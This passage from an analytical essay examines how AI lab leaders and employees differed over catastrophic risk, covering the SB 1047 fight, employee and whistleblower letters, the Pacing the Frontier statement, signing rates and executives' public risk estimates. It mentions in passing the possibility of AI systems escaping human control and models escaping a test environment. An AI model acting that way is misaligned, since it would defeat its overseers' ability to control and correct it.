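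Among senior people at the labs, Yann LeCun, Meta's chief scientist, dissented most clearly about the risk. He wrote on X that the bill's backers were acting on an illusion of existential risk. He had been saying similar things to varied audiences for years, which suggests that he believed them. Meta's official letter was less dismissive of the danger than he was.

The executives who wrote for the labs argued against the bill but mostly did not dispute the risk. If Kwon had privately thought the danger was negligible, saying so would have been an obvious and powerful argument against the bill, and he did not make it. This is some evidence that OpenAI's leaders took the risk seriously, but it is not strong. They had described AI as potentially catastrophic for years, and telling a senator otherwise would have raised questions about which account was true.

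In their written positions, Kwon and Amodei differed most over Congress. Both thought that the federal government was in principle the best regulator of weapons risks. Amodei expected serious misuse to become possible "in as little as 1-3 years" and feared that Congress would not act by then. Kwon pointed to bills that OpenAI had endorsed, including one to give a new federal AI safety institute the backing of Congress, but he gave no date by which binding rules would be needed. The need for a state law depended on how soon Congress would act, because if it did nothing, opposing the state law would mean having no law at all. Congress passed no law on the safety of frontier models that year or the next. SB 1047 would have given way to federal law wherever the two conflicted, so it would not have prevented the national rules that Kwon wanted, though it might have made the companies more or less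 eager to lobby for them.

Amodei offered an explanation for such disagreements that doesn't involve money. He wrote that AI's rapid progress made rules urgent but also meant that nobody yet knew which safety practices worked. Two well-informed people could weigh the need to act quickly against the danger of writing bad practices into law and reach different conclusions. He thought this dilemma was an important cause of the split among experts over SB 1047. It could also explain a split between an executive and an engineer who agree about AI's dangers.

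### The reply from two former employees

The day after Kwon wrote, William Saunders, a former member of OpenAI's technical staff, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance there, sent their own letter to Newsom and the legislature's leaders. In *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers* (Saunders and Kokotajlo, 2024), they wrote that they had joined the company to help make its systems safe and resigned because they no longer trusted it to do so. They were "disappointed but not surprised" by OpenAI's opposition.

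They answered each of Kwon's arguments. Federal efforts, they wrote, did nothing to stop a company from releasing a product that would foreseeably cause a catastrophe, and congressional leaders had said openly that they did not want to pass meaningful rules. In their view, the labs had already promised the White House, and governments meeting in Seoul, to do most of what the bill would require, so the bill would mainly make them prove they were doing it. They argued that leaving California would be pointless because the bill would apply to anyone doing business there, and that OpenAI had not carried out a similar threat over the European Union's AI Act.

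They also described events inside the company that outsiders could not have seen. Their most specific example was the release of GPT-4 in India in violation of OpenAI's safety procedures. Kokotajlo told The Markup that this happened in 2022, when Microsoft gave an early version of an OpenAI model to a few thousand users without approval. He believed that with SB 1047 in force, the release would not have happened or an employee would have reported it promptly. The two men acknowledged that no catastrophe followed, but they attributed this to the weakness of the models at the time, not to the companies' safety procedures.

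The letter's harshest charge was that Altman was a hypocrite, because he had called for regulation in testimony to Congress and now opposed an actual bill. He had also written, in an email that later surfaced in Musk's lawsuit, that OpenAI would "aggressively support all regulation". An OpenAI spokesperson complained of a "mischaracterization of our position on SB 1047", Digital Trends reports. The company had a case on one point. Altman had asked for a federal agency in his 2023 testimony, so Kwon had not invented the preference for federal rules as an excuse to oppose the bill. But that preference committed OpenAI to very little while Congress was doing nothing.

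Saunders and Kokotajlo were not neutral either. They had publicly broken with OpenAI, and Kokotajlo had staked his reputation on the claim that it was reckless. They left before the company took its position on the bill, so their letter is not evidence of what people still working there thought of that position. The letter shows that they had wanted OpenAI to succeed at its stated mission, which they cited in their complaint.

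### Who signed in September

The larger letter followed on 9 September, after the bill had passed and while Newsom was deciding whether to sign it. The signers warned of severe risks but gave no probability and no date beyond "soon", whereas Amodei had given a window of one to three years in his letter. They also told Newsom that it was "feasible and appropriate" for companies to test their most powerful models for severe harms and to put reasonable safeguards in place, and they called the bill "a meaningful step forward". In supporting these measures and the bill, the signers at OpenAI, Google and Meta openly contradicted their employers.

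Tech.co counted 113 signers at publication. Axios reported around 120, and by the end of the month the bill's sponsors claimed more than 120. The signers included current and former employees, and some signed anonymously. Among them were Hinton and Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's team on controlling future superhuman systems before he moved to Anthropic. Saunders and Kokotajlo, who had published the same view in August, also signed.

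The San Francisco Standard's figure of 37 signers at opposing companies came from a reporter's count of the list, not from the organisers. Tech.co describes the anonymous signers as additional to the 37. If any of those anonymous signers worked at OpenAI, Google or Meta, the number of dissenters was higher. The other 76 or so signers included former employees, people at Anthropic and xAI, and the anonymous signers. None of them publicly contradicted a current employer under their own name by signing.

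These 37 signers were a very small share of the companies' staff. The New York Times reported that September that OpenAI had more than 1,700 employees, so its 15 signers were a little under 1% of the staff. Time had reported in August that nearly 200 signers of a different letter, about military contracts, were around 5% of Google DeepMind. That implies a staff of about 4,000, so the 19 Google DeepMind signers of the SB 1047 letter were about 0.5%. Meta had about 70,000 employees, most of whom did not work on AI research, so a percentage for its three signers would mean little.

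More than 99% of the staff at OpenAI and Google DeepMind therefore gave no indication of their views. If half of OpenAI's employees privately supported the bill, the company's 15 signers would be fewer than 2% of the supporters, and dissent would have been widespread but mostly silent. If only 5% supported it, the signers would be about 18% of the supporters, and most of the company would have been indifferent or agreed with the executives. The letter is consistent with both cases. It proves that some well-placed people disagreed with their employers strongly enough to say so, but not that staff in general did.

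The published totals don't separate Anthropic's current staff from the other signers, so its signing rate can't be compared with OpenAI's. Signing was presumably safer at Anthropic, where the chief executive had already come out mildly in favour of the bill. A much higher rate there would suggest that fear kept some OpenAI staff from signing, but it could also mean only that Anthropic had hired more people who worried about catastrophe, since its concern about that risk was part of its appeal to recruits. The signing rates alone couldn't show which explanation was right.

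Employees who opposed the bill had less reason to organise, because their companies' lobbyists and lawyers were already making their case. A Google researcher who disagreed with Friend's letter had no other way to get her view to the governor. LeCun was a conspicuous exception among the bill's opponents, but no group of frontier lab employees published a rival letter of comparable size. A public petition, *Open Letter*, gathered signatures asking Newsom for a veto, but its organisers did not oppose all AI safety laws and called for higher standards for them.

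The 37 took a risk by signing the letter, which makes it stronger evidence of their views, though it is hard to say how large the risk was. OpenAI had by then dropped the terms that stopped departing staff from criticising it, but those who signed by name still accepted some risk for a bill that might never become law. A few may have valued the approval of friends in the AI safety community, which would have partly offset that risk.

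### The veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, for reasons that did not closely follow the companies'. He objected that the bill applied to models based only on their size and cost, though smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that a law aimed at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. He agreed with Wiener that the state should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he rejected Kwon's central argument that California had no role in regulating risks to national security.

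Wiener criticised the veto message, summing it up as saying that the bill "doesn't go far enough, yet goes too far" (Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates*, 2024). He also noted that the companies acknowledged that the risks were real and growing. Teri Olle, whose organisation co-sponsored the bill, blamed the power of a "deep pocketed tech industry". The industry did lobby hard, and Newsom had said in public that he feared damaging California's lead in AI. But his reasons for the veto differed from the companies' reasons for opposing the bill, so it is hard to tell how much they influenced him. The employees' letter did not change his mind.

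### Later state bills and OpenAI's change of position

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts to advise on a replacement, and Wiener wrote SB 53 with the group's work in mind. The new bill, which Newsom signed in September 2025, required much less of the labs. Large developers had to publish their safety frameworks, report serious incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers. Wiener dropped the shutdown requirement, the compulsory audits and the penalties that rose with the cost of training.

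Anthropic endorsed SB 53 shortly before it passed. OpenAI neither endorsed the bill nor attacked it as it had SB 1047. In an August 2025 letter to California, OpenAI (2025) asked the state to avoid "duplication and inconsistencies" with other governments' rules. The company had just announced that it would sign the European Union's code of practice for general AI models, and it said the code already contained requirements similar to many that California was considering. It had also agreed to let a federal centre test its models for national security risks. Kwon had wanted the state to leave frontier safety to the federal government a year earlier, but the company now seemed willing to accept state rules if they matched rules it had already accepted.

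In 2026 it went further, backing the Illinois transparency bill, SB 315, and independent auditing in California, where SB 813 and AB 1405 both addressed outside checks on AI systems. As first introduced in 2025, SB 813 would also have given a company some legal protection if an approved private body certified its model. A lab could support that design because it wanted outside checks on its work or because it wanted a defence against lawsuits. SB 1047 would also have required audits, but it would have clarified a lab's liability for catastrophes, and a certificate like SB 813's would reduce that liability.

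Researchers at OpenAI claim some credit for the company's change of position, and Curi found some support for their claim. An OpenAI investor told her that chief executives must embrace regulation to keep their best researchers. A source close to the Trump administration complained that researchers had "neutered" the company. Neither had an obvious reason to flatter the researchers, though the second was annoyed with OpenAI and may have wanted someone to blame. A White House official disagreed and called the company an incredible partner. All these people spoke anonymously, and the researchers have an interest in believing that they changed the company's policy.

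The timing only partly supports the researchers' account. Fifteen OpenAI employees signed the letter in 2024, and the company did not change its position. Its tone had softened by August 2025, well before more than a thousand lab employees signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026. Staff may have been arguing privately throughout, but outside rules had also changed. Once Europe had a code and California had a law, another similar bill would burden OpenAI far less than the first one would have. That would make the company friendlier to state regulation even without pressure from employees.

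OpenAI's explanation, that its positions follow what it sees in its technology, is incomplete. In 2024 Kwon argued that the rules should be federal, not that the models were too weak to need them. More capable models are not by themselves a reason to prefer rules from Illinois to rules from Washington. They become a reason if the company also concludes that Congress will not act in time, as Amodei had argued two years earlier and as Saunders and Kokotajlo also argued. OpenAI may well have reached that conclusion as its systems improved, and the break-in at Hugging Face would have given it a strong reason to, but the spokesperson did not say so.

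The two explanations also overlap. Executives mostly learn what the models can do from the researchers who build and test them. A safety team that shows its managers an alarming result and asks them to support an auditing bill is both informing and pressuring them. The spokesperson did not deny that staff had influence, and told Curi that there was "a lot of debate inside OpenAI".

The effects of growing capabilities and staff pressure would be easier to separate if the labs had moved at different speeds. Google has comparably capable models, so if capabilities were driving policy, it should have moved about as far as OpenAI. If staff pressure was responsible, the companies whose researchers were most outspoken and hardest to replace should have moved first and furthest. Minutes or emails from the weeks before OpenAI endorsed the California bill would be better evidence. Without them, it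 is reasonable to believe that researchers made it harder for the company to keep resisting, and perhaps hastened its late endorsement. It is much less clear that they changed its leaders' views of the danger, which Kwon had not disputed.

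## Public statements signed by staff, executives or both

In the dispute over SB 1047, executives wrote letters for their companies, and staff who disagreed wrote a separate one. At other times, leaders and staff have signed the same text, or staff have signed without their leaders. Between 2023 and 2026, people at the frontier labs signed four prominent statements about catastrophic risk. The requests in them were addressed to different people and ranged from ones that would have cost the signatories' employers nothing to ones that would have cost them much of their future business.

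### A sentence that asked for nothing

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit in San Francisco, published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. Signers agreed that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed by the time it came out, according to *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023). They included Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, but not Meta's leaders.

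Signing committed an employer to almost nothing, because the statement has no addressee, deadline or required action. The organisers deliberately kept it short. They wrote that people found it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks, and they wanted it to become common knowledge that many experts had them. They were trying to solve the problem Kuran described, in which each person waits for others to speak first. Because three chief executives had signed, a junior researcher at one of their companies risked little by adding her name.

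The lab chiefs had said in their own names that what they were building might end humanity, and no later joint statement is as blunt. A person who put the chance at 1% could have signed as sincerely as one who put it at 50%, so the signatures show that some leaders and staff took the danger seriously, but not whether they agreed on how likely it was.

### Requests to the signers' own employers

*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* is a June 2024 statement in which current and former employees of AI companies made requests of those companies. They warned of risks ranging from deeper inequality to a loss of control "potentially resulting in human extinction", and noted that the companies had acknowledged these risks. They objected that the companies kept too much secret and that confidentiality agreements stopped insiders from telling the public.

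"A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence" asked each company for four promises. The company would not make or enforce agreements that forbid people to criticise it over risk. It would give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent body. It would also support "a culture of open criticism", in the words The Hill quoted, and would not punish people who went public after the other routes had failed. These promises would not have slowed training, but they would have weakened a company's control over what outsiders learned about it. A company that made them alone would have risked embarrassments that its rivals avoided.

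Thirteen people signed "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". TIME counted eleven current or former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind. Six withheld their names, including everyone who still worked at OpenAI. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only person to sign by name while working at a frontier lab. The anonymous signatures are better evidence of fear of retaliation than the low signing rates on the SB 1047 letter, because these signers had decided to speak and withheld only their names. They had some reason to be careful, since the public had learned weeks earlier that OpenAI's exit agreements threatened the equity of departing staff who criticised the company.

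No executive signed the letter, which was addressed to company leaders. A chief executive who agreed with it could simply have made the promises it asked for, so the lack of executive signatures is weaker evidence of disagreement than it would be on a letter to a government.

In early 2026, hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees also signed an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", urging their leaders not to let the US Department of War use the companies' models for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that kill without human oversight. Anthropic had already refused to allow these uses. According to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*, OpenAI and Google were reportedly negotiating to take up the arrangement that Anthropic had rejected. The signatories accused officials of trying to "divide each company with fear that the other will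 give in".

The request put a government contract at risk, and only the two companies would have borne that loss. Yet hundreds signed, compared with 13 for the Right to Warn. The request was easier to support because staff were asking leaders to keep an existing limit, not accept a new one, and Altman had said publicly that he shared Anthropic's limits. It also helped that more people were signing. They wrote that the officials' strategy "only works if none of us know where the others stand", which is the Center for AI Safety's argument for common knowledge, applied to a negotiation. OpenAI soon reached its own agreement with the department and said the agreement preserved the limits, though critics doubted that the terms were as strict.

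### A ban that would bind everyone

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from powerful technology, has twice called for industry-wide limits. In March 2023 it published a letter calling on all labs to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Musk signed it and announced xAI that July. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis did not sign, although all three signed the one-sentence statement on extinction risk from AI two months later. In a later essay, summarised in Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes*, Amodei wrote that he saw little sense in slowing down then because models were too weak to act coherently on their own or to carry out serious deception or cyberattacks.

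The institute's second request, in October 2025, went further by calling for a ban on building superintelligence. The ban would last until most scientists agreed that people could build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly backed the idea. *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and 'AI godfathers' call on AI* (Nolan, 2025) describes superintelligence as a hypothetical technology that could exceed the intelligence of all humanity. The Center for AI Safety reported more than 50,000 signatures in its newsletter, and the Future of Life Institute later counted almost 65,000.

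Few signers of the October 2025 Superintelligence Statement came from the labs. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025) lists six current staff at Anthropic, four at OpenAI and five at Google DeepMind, none of them in leadership. It lists no signers at Meta or xAI, though the institute's newsletter mentions researchers from Meta, who may have been former employees. The institute wanted insiders to sign, so it had little reason to undercount them.

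Among the companies checked, Peng Zhang of the Chinese developer z.AI was the only chief executive who had signed the call for a ban on going beyond the frontier. He may have agreed with it, but such a ban would also hurt a company behind the leaders less than the leaders themselves. The American labs openly aimed to build superintelligence, and Meta had named its new AI division Meta Superintelligence Labs only a few months earlier.

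The small number of staff signers is as informative as the absence of executives. If most engineers had privately wanted a halt and only their bosses had stood in the way, they could easily have signed anonymously or as one low-profile name among tens of thousands. Most may have disagreed with a ban, or felt awkward calling for one while being paid to build what it would forbid. But the institute gathered signatures from the general public, including celebrities and politicians, and many lab employees may never have been asked personally to sign. An organiser inside each company can greatly affect how many people sign.

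### Pacing the Frontier

More than a thousand employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement about slowing AI development published on 28 July 2026. It begins with the hope that AI could make the future dramatically better. The signers write that the leading companies think they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They say industry, government and society "may need the option to buy time", but competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and the world lacks the tools to slow everyone together. They therefore ask the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

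The signatories did not yet ask anyone to slow down, and they did not say what the tools would be. Lauren Deason, an engineer at Meta who signed, commented that the phrase about pacing the frontier needed much more clarity. An agreement to slow down would probably require a way for each side to check what the other was training, and rules on when to slow and who decides. Developing these would require little of the labs. If governments later used them, every participating lab would be delayed, but in theory none would fall behind the others.

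The number of signers rose quickly from 1,134 at launch (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). The statement's page showed 1,171 on 29 July, Willison reported 1,324 a few days later, and the total eventually reached 1,386.

*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list on the code-sharing site GitHub, showed 533 signers from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta on launch day. The others came mostly from smaller AI companies. A later claim that nearly 400 OpenAI employees signed is plausible, because OpenAI would have had about 403 of the final 1,386 signers if its share had stayed the same.

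Using headcounts from LinkedIn, the AI researcher Andrew Trask calculated that 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's had signed the letter, as Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. The Google DeepMind figure is probably too high, since the signatories include people from other parts of Google, such as its cloud business. LinkedIn headcounts are also approximate.

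#### Which leaders signed

Other signers included Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, and Jasjeet Sekhon, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. Anthropic co-founders Jared Kaplan, Jack Clark and Benjamin Mann signed alongside Amodei. Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down* also names Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had left to start his own company. Neither was on the list on the first day.

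Altman, Hassabis, Zuckerberg and Musk are not named on the launch-day list. It includes 267 anonymous signers, but a chief executive had little reason to sign anonymously. Altman nevertheless supported the statement. On 29 July he told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its language, and that he had discussed with White House officials the "need" to pace development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). He did not say which words the company had changed.

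Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the request. OpenAI wrote that the world would need to pace AI's advance "at some point in the future" if the acceleration became great enough, and that it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. Anthropic said it supported the petition and pointed to research it had published the month before. In an earlier post quoted by the Daily Caller News Foundation, Anthropic said that an option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development would be good for the world, but warned that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it only let the least cautious developers catch up. Gold (2026) reports in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that Meta declined to comment and Google did not immediately respond.

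Anthropic's leaders had taken the position before more than 500 employees signed the statement, and OpenAI helped shape its text. The statement is therefore poor evidence of a staff revolt. It may still reflect staff influence, because researchers could have persuaded their executives in the months before it came out. The wording may also have been milder than what many of the signers would have written themselves.

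#### What the signers meant

Comments that some signers left on the site show how much they disagree, and The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* also reports disagreement among them. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, an operations manager at Anthropic, called building systems smarter than humans without knowing how to control them "an insane and suicidal thing to do". Her colleague Jeremy Hadfield did not believe the current pace was dangerous yet. Micah Carroll of OpenAI thought the world might urgently want a coordinated slowdown or an indefinite ban, while Nate Kratzer, a data scientist at Meta, thought good outcomes were most likely. Danny Sawyer of Google feared that a slowdown could do more harm than good, and signed because he wanted any attempt at one to be well planned.

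Few leaders commented. Zhao, the chief scientist at Meta, wrote that AI would lead to "unprecedented social and safety risks". Dawn Song, a vice president there, called deliberate pacing a "heavy-handed and potentially extreme measure" that might never be necessary, but argued that nobody could design it safely in the middle of a crisis. Both sounded less worried than some engineers and more worried than others. Two people are too few to compare leaders with staff, and those who commented may have held stronger views than those who didn't.

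Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of extinction from AI, thought the statement played down the danger. He argued that readers would take the phrase "address emerging risks" to mean problems like models escaping a test environment, while many signers meant the end of human control. Mowshowitz agreed that the phrase was ambiguous but defended it. He thought the statement went about as far as it could while remaining something so many senior people could sign. If he is right, leaders and staff agreed partly because the organisers chose wording that left out their differences.

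Coxon signed in July as an Anthropic employee and resigned in September. He then wrote that executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" while expressing fear in private, according to TheWrap's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*. Nothing in his signature had shown how alarmed he was, and the same could be true of any other signer, including the executives.

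### Does the cost to the employer explain who signs?

The table compares the four risk statements and the letter on military use.

| Statement | Request | Addressee | Cost to the signers' employers | Lab staff who signed | Lab leaders who signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on AI Risk, May 2023 | Treat extinction risk as a global priority | Nobody in particular | Almost none | Many | Altman, Amodei, Hassabis |
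| A Right to Warn, June 2024 | Let insiders criticise and report | The labs | Less control over what the public hears | 13, current and former | None |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Ban superintelligence until it is safe and the public agrees | Nobody in particular | The product they hoped to build | 15 current staff | None at the American labs |
| We Will Not Be Divided, early 2026 | Keep limits on military use | Google's and OpenAI's leaders | Possibly a government contract | Hundreds | Leaders were the addressees |
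| Pacing the Frontier, July 2026 | Develop tools for slowing AI | US government | Little now, and a shared delay if governments use them | Most of the 1,386 | Amodei, Pachocki, Chen and others |

Leaders and staff may tend to agree on requests that are general or bind all companies, and disagree on those that bind only their own employer. The one-sentence statement of 2023 and Pacing the Frontier fit this pattern. The Right to Warn does too, but it is weaker evidence because it was addressed to the leaders, who were unlikely to sign it. The military letter fits less well. Its signers asked for limits that would burden only their own employers, but Altman said he agreed with those limits, so the two sides disagreed less about the limits than about whether a contract would protect them.

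Fear of losing ground to competitors does not explain why the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed neither of the Future of Life Institute's two requests, since the six-month pause and the worldwide ban on superintelligence would have applied to every company. It also does not explain why some companies opposed SB 1047, which would have covered their rivals too.

A rule that slows every lab can keep each one from losing market share to rivals, but the market itself may still be smaller. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a market is worth $100 billion a year and a lab holds 30% of it, or $30 billion. If the lab slows alone and its share falls to 10%, it loses $20 billion. If all the labs slow and the market is worth only $80 billion, it keeps its 30% share and loses $6 billion. But if a ban on the most advanced systems holds the market to $40 billion, it loses $18 billion.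 An executive who cared only about revenue would prefer a joint slowdown to slowing alone, but would have almost as much reason to resist the ban as to resist slowing alone.

This explains the table better than the first reading does, because leaders signed when granting the request would have cost their company little at the time, whether or not it bound everyone. But an executive who did not care about money might have signed the same statements. Amodei said he had opposed slowing down in 2023 because the models were still weak, and many people with no stake in the labs think a ban on superintelligence would be unworkable or would hand the lead to whoever broke it. Requests that would cost a company more also tend to be more specific, which gives people more to disagree with.

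Companies also disagree with one another when a position would burden some more than others. Days before Pacing the Frontier came out, the industry had split over a letter in favour of open-weight models, which anyone can download and change. Willison notes that Anthropic, which does not release its models that way, did not sign it. An outsider could have guessed that result from each company's business, without knowing what anyone there believed about risk.

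#### What staff did when signing was cheap

Signing rates rose between the 2024 SB 1047 statement and Pacing the Frontier two years later. Excluding anonymous signers, as the 2024 count did, the rate went from a little under 1% to about 2.6% of staff at OpenAI, and from about 0.5% to about 1.2% at Google, or less if only DeepMind is counted. OpenAI had gone from opposing its staff's request to endorsing it, while Google had said nothing in public. If fear of the employer were the main reason staff stayed silent, company approval should have produced a jump in signing. OpenAI's rate did rise somewhat more than Google's, as one would expect if approval helped, but two rough estimates are weak evidence.

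More than 96% of OpenAI's employees did not sign a statement that the company had endorsed and its chief scientist had signed. Some disagreed with it, and others presumably hadn't seen it or don't sign petitions. The same must have been true of many who didn't sign the SB 1047 letter, so it would be a mistake to attribute most of their silence to fear. Signers were probably also more senior on average than their colleagues, since Mowshowitz thought the organisers had concentrated on well-known people.

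Rates of anonymous signing only partly support the idea that a company's approval makes signing safer. Nearly half of the Right to Warn signers withheld their names, compared with fewer than a quarter of those who signed Pacing the Frontier on the first day. The differences between companies fit the idea less well. By a count of the entries in akrolsmir's copy, more than a third of Google's signers were anonymous, compared with about a quarter of Anthropic's and under a fifth of OpenAI's and Meta's. Anthropic's chief executive had signed the statement and Meta had not endorsed it, so Anthropic employees should have felt safer signing than Meta employees. Anthropic employees may have had other reasons to stay anonymous, such as avoiding attention online. At Meta, perhaps only people who were already comfortable speaking out signed at all.

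Anthropic's high signing rate may reflect who it hired as well as its leaders' approval. William Saunders and Daniel Ziegler, two of the former OpenAI employees who signed the Right to Warn letter by name, appear on the 2026 list as Anthropic staff. When worried people change labs, the signing rate falls at the lab they leave and rises at the one they join, even if nobody's views change.

xAI is a harder case for the view that leaders set the tone. Musk had supported SB 1047 and signed the 2023 call for a pause, but Mowshowitz found his company conspicuously missing from Pacing the Frontier. Its staff may not have been asked, or the people who chose to work there may have been less worried than those who chose Anthropic.

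#### What else had changed by 2026

Changes in the evidence about AI contributed to the agreement in July 2026, as did the wording of Pacing the Frontier and how easy it was to sign. OpenAI had disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face a week earlier. Walker Smith, a data engineer at Meta, cited it in his comment as "a clear and undeniable warning sign" that people were not ready for such systems. Mowshowitz, who had favoured preparing for a slowdown but not starting one yet, wrote that the incident might mean OpenAI needed to halt and fix its models.

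Staff had also seen AI take over parts of their own work. Nicholas Joseph, who leads pretraining (the first and largest stage of building a model) at Anthropic, wrote that the models did more of the work every month and had greatly increased his team's rate of progress. Alex Cloud, a researcher at Anthropic, said he had written his own code a year earlier but no longer did. Executives could see the same change in their companies' output. If leaders and staff had disagreed earlier because they had different information, this kind of evidence would bring their views closer.

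The incident and the mild wording would both have raised the number of signatures, so the July list can't show which mattered more. Recirculating the 2025 superintelligence statement inside the labs would help separate the two. If hundreds of employees signed a ban they had ignored a year earlier, it would show that the incident had changed their minds, and if only a few did, it would show that the wording mattered more. So far, leaders have gone further than the July statement required. Its signers asked only for the means to slow down, but by mid-September Amodei was calling on the industry to use its time to slow, and Altman, Musk and Hassabis had publicly backed him.

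## What executives tell the public, lawmakers and investors

Signing a shared statement shows little about how worried the signer is. Executives reveal more when they choose their own words, and the heads of the five labs have talked about catastrophe for years to senators, podcast hosts and shareholders. If one of them tells two audiences different things in the same month, they probably haven't changed their mind.

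### Altman before two Senate committees

On 16 May 2023 Altman testified to a Senate judiciary subcommittee. Its chairman, Richard Blumenthal, quoted Altman's 2015 view that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, then suggested that he might have been thinking of jobs. Altman discussed jobs in his reply. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist testifying beside him, pointed out that Altman had not told the senators his worst fear. Altman then said he feared causing "significant harm to the world" and that if the technology goes wrong, "it can go quite wrong". He asked Congress to create an agency that would license the most capable models and could revoke those licences.

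Six days later OpenAI published *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), a post under the names of Altman and two other leaders. It referred to "the possibility of existential risk" and proposed an international authority to inspect the most powerful projects, modeled on the UN's nuclear watchdog. It also suggested limiting how fast frontier capability could grow each year. On 30 May Altman signed the one-sentence statement on extinction. He had become blunter within two weeks, too short a time for his belief to have changed much. But the senator had suggested a less alarming subject, and people are usually vaguer when answering aloud than when editing a blog post.

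Altman returned to the Senate on 8 May 2025, this time before the commerce committee. Its Republican chairman, Ted Cruz, wanted light regulation and had called the hearing to discuss beating China. Altman told the committee that requiring government approval before companies released powerful models would be "disastrous" for American leadership, although two years earlier he had asked for licensing, a form of government approval.

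Altman's policy position had changed much more than his stated view of the risk. At a Federal Reserve conference in July 2025 he listed three things that frightened him, including a hostile power getting superintelligence first and people losing control of an AI system. He may have told each committee what its chairman wanted to hear. Or he may have changed his mind about licences, either because the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model close to the best American ones in January 2025 or because two years had passed without a disaster. The hearings differed in both date and politics, so comparing them can't show which explanation is right.

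Two statements Altman made in the summer of 2026 are closer together in time, and the one to investors is slightly weaker. In July he told reporters of the "need" to pace AI development. Later, on the investing podcast *Invest Like the Best*, he said "we may have to" pace it so that society could prepare, Axios reports.

### The numbers leaders give

The table lists what the five leaders have said about the risk itself.

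| Date | Leader | Setting | Stated risk view |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Altman | Senate hearing | Could go "quite wrong"; no number |
| July 2023 | Amodei | Senate hearing | Within two to three years, AI might help many more people mount large biological attacks; no overall number |
| September 2023 | Musk | Reporters, after a closed Senate forum | A chance "above zero" that AI kills everyone, though a low one |
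| October 2023 | Amodei | Podcast | 10–25% chance of a catastrophe on the scale of civilisation |
| October 2023 | Hassabis | Newspaper interview | As serious as climate change; no number |
| March 2024 | Musk | Conference for entrepreneurs | 10–20% chance that AI ends humanity |
| February 2025 | Musk | Joe Rogan's podcast | About 20% chance of annihilation |
| July 2025 | Altman | Federal Reserve conference | Loss of control among three main fears; no number |
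| July 2025 | Hassabis | Podcast | "Non-zero" and probably not negligible; declined to give a number |
| July 2025 | Zuckerberg | Essay on Meta's website | "Novel safety concerns"; no number |
| September 2025 | Amodei | Axios conference in Washington | 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" |

The numerical estimates all come from podcasts and conference talks, and none from testimony or securities filings. Leaders may sound more alarmed in settings where a striking figure pleases the host and has few consequences for them. The difference may also reflect the questions they get, since podcast hosts ask for a number and senators tend to ask about laws.

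The estimates don't all refer to the same outcome. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, describes Amodei's 10–25% as the probability that AI destroys humanity. In 2023, Amodei was talking about something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation, including through people misusing the models. Many people might survive such a disaster, so his estimate for extinction alone is presumably lower. Musk's 10–20% was for the end of humanity, so he may be the more pessimistic of the two, although he also said that the likely benefits outweighed the danger.

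Musk's estimate of the risk from AI rose from a low chance to 10–20% in six months. He had founded xAI before he made either statement, and sounding more alarmed should, if anything, have hurt its business. When he launched Grok 4 in July 2025, he said AI would probably be good for humanity, and that even if it wasn't, he would like to be alive to see it. A person with that attitude can sincerely give a frightening estimate and keep building AI, so his continued work on AI is poor evidence that he doesn't believe his estimate.

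Hassabis declined to put a number on the risk because he thought it would imply more precision than anyone has. That is a respectable scientific reason, and also a convenient one for an executive at a publicly traded company. Asked at Davos in January 2026 whether he would support a pause if every other company and country joined, he said he thought so, which suggests he takes the danger seriously enough to make a large sacrifice if his competitors do too.

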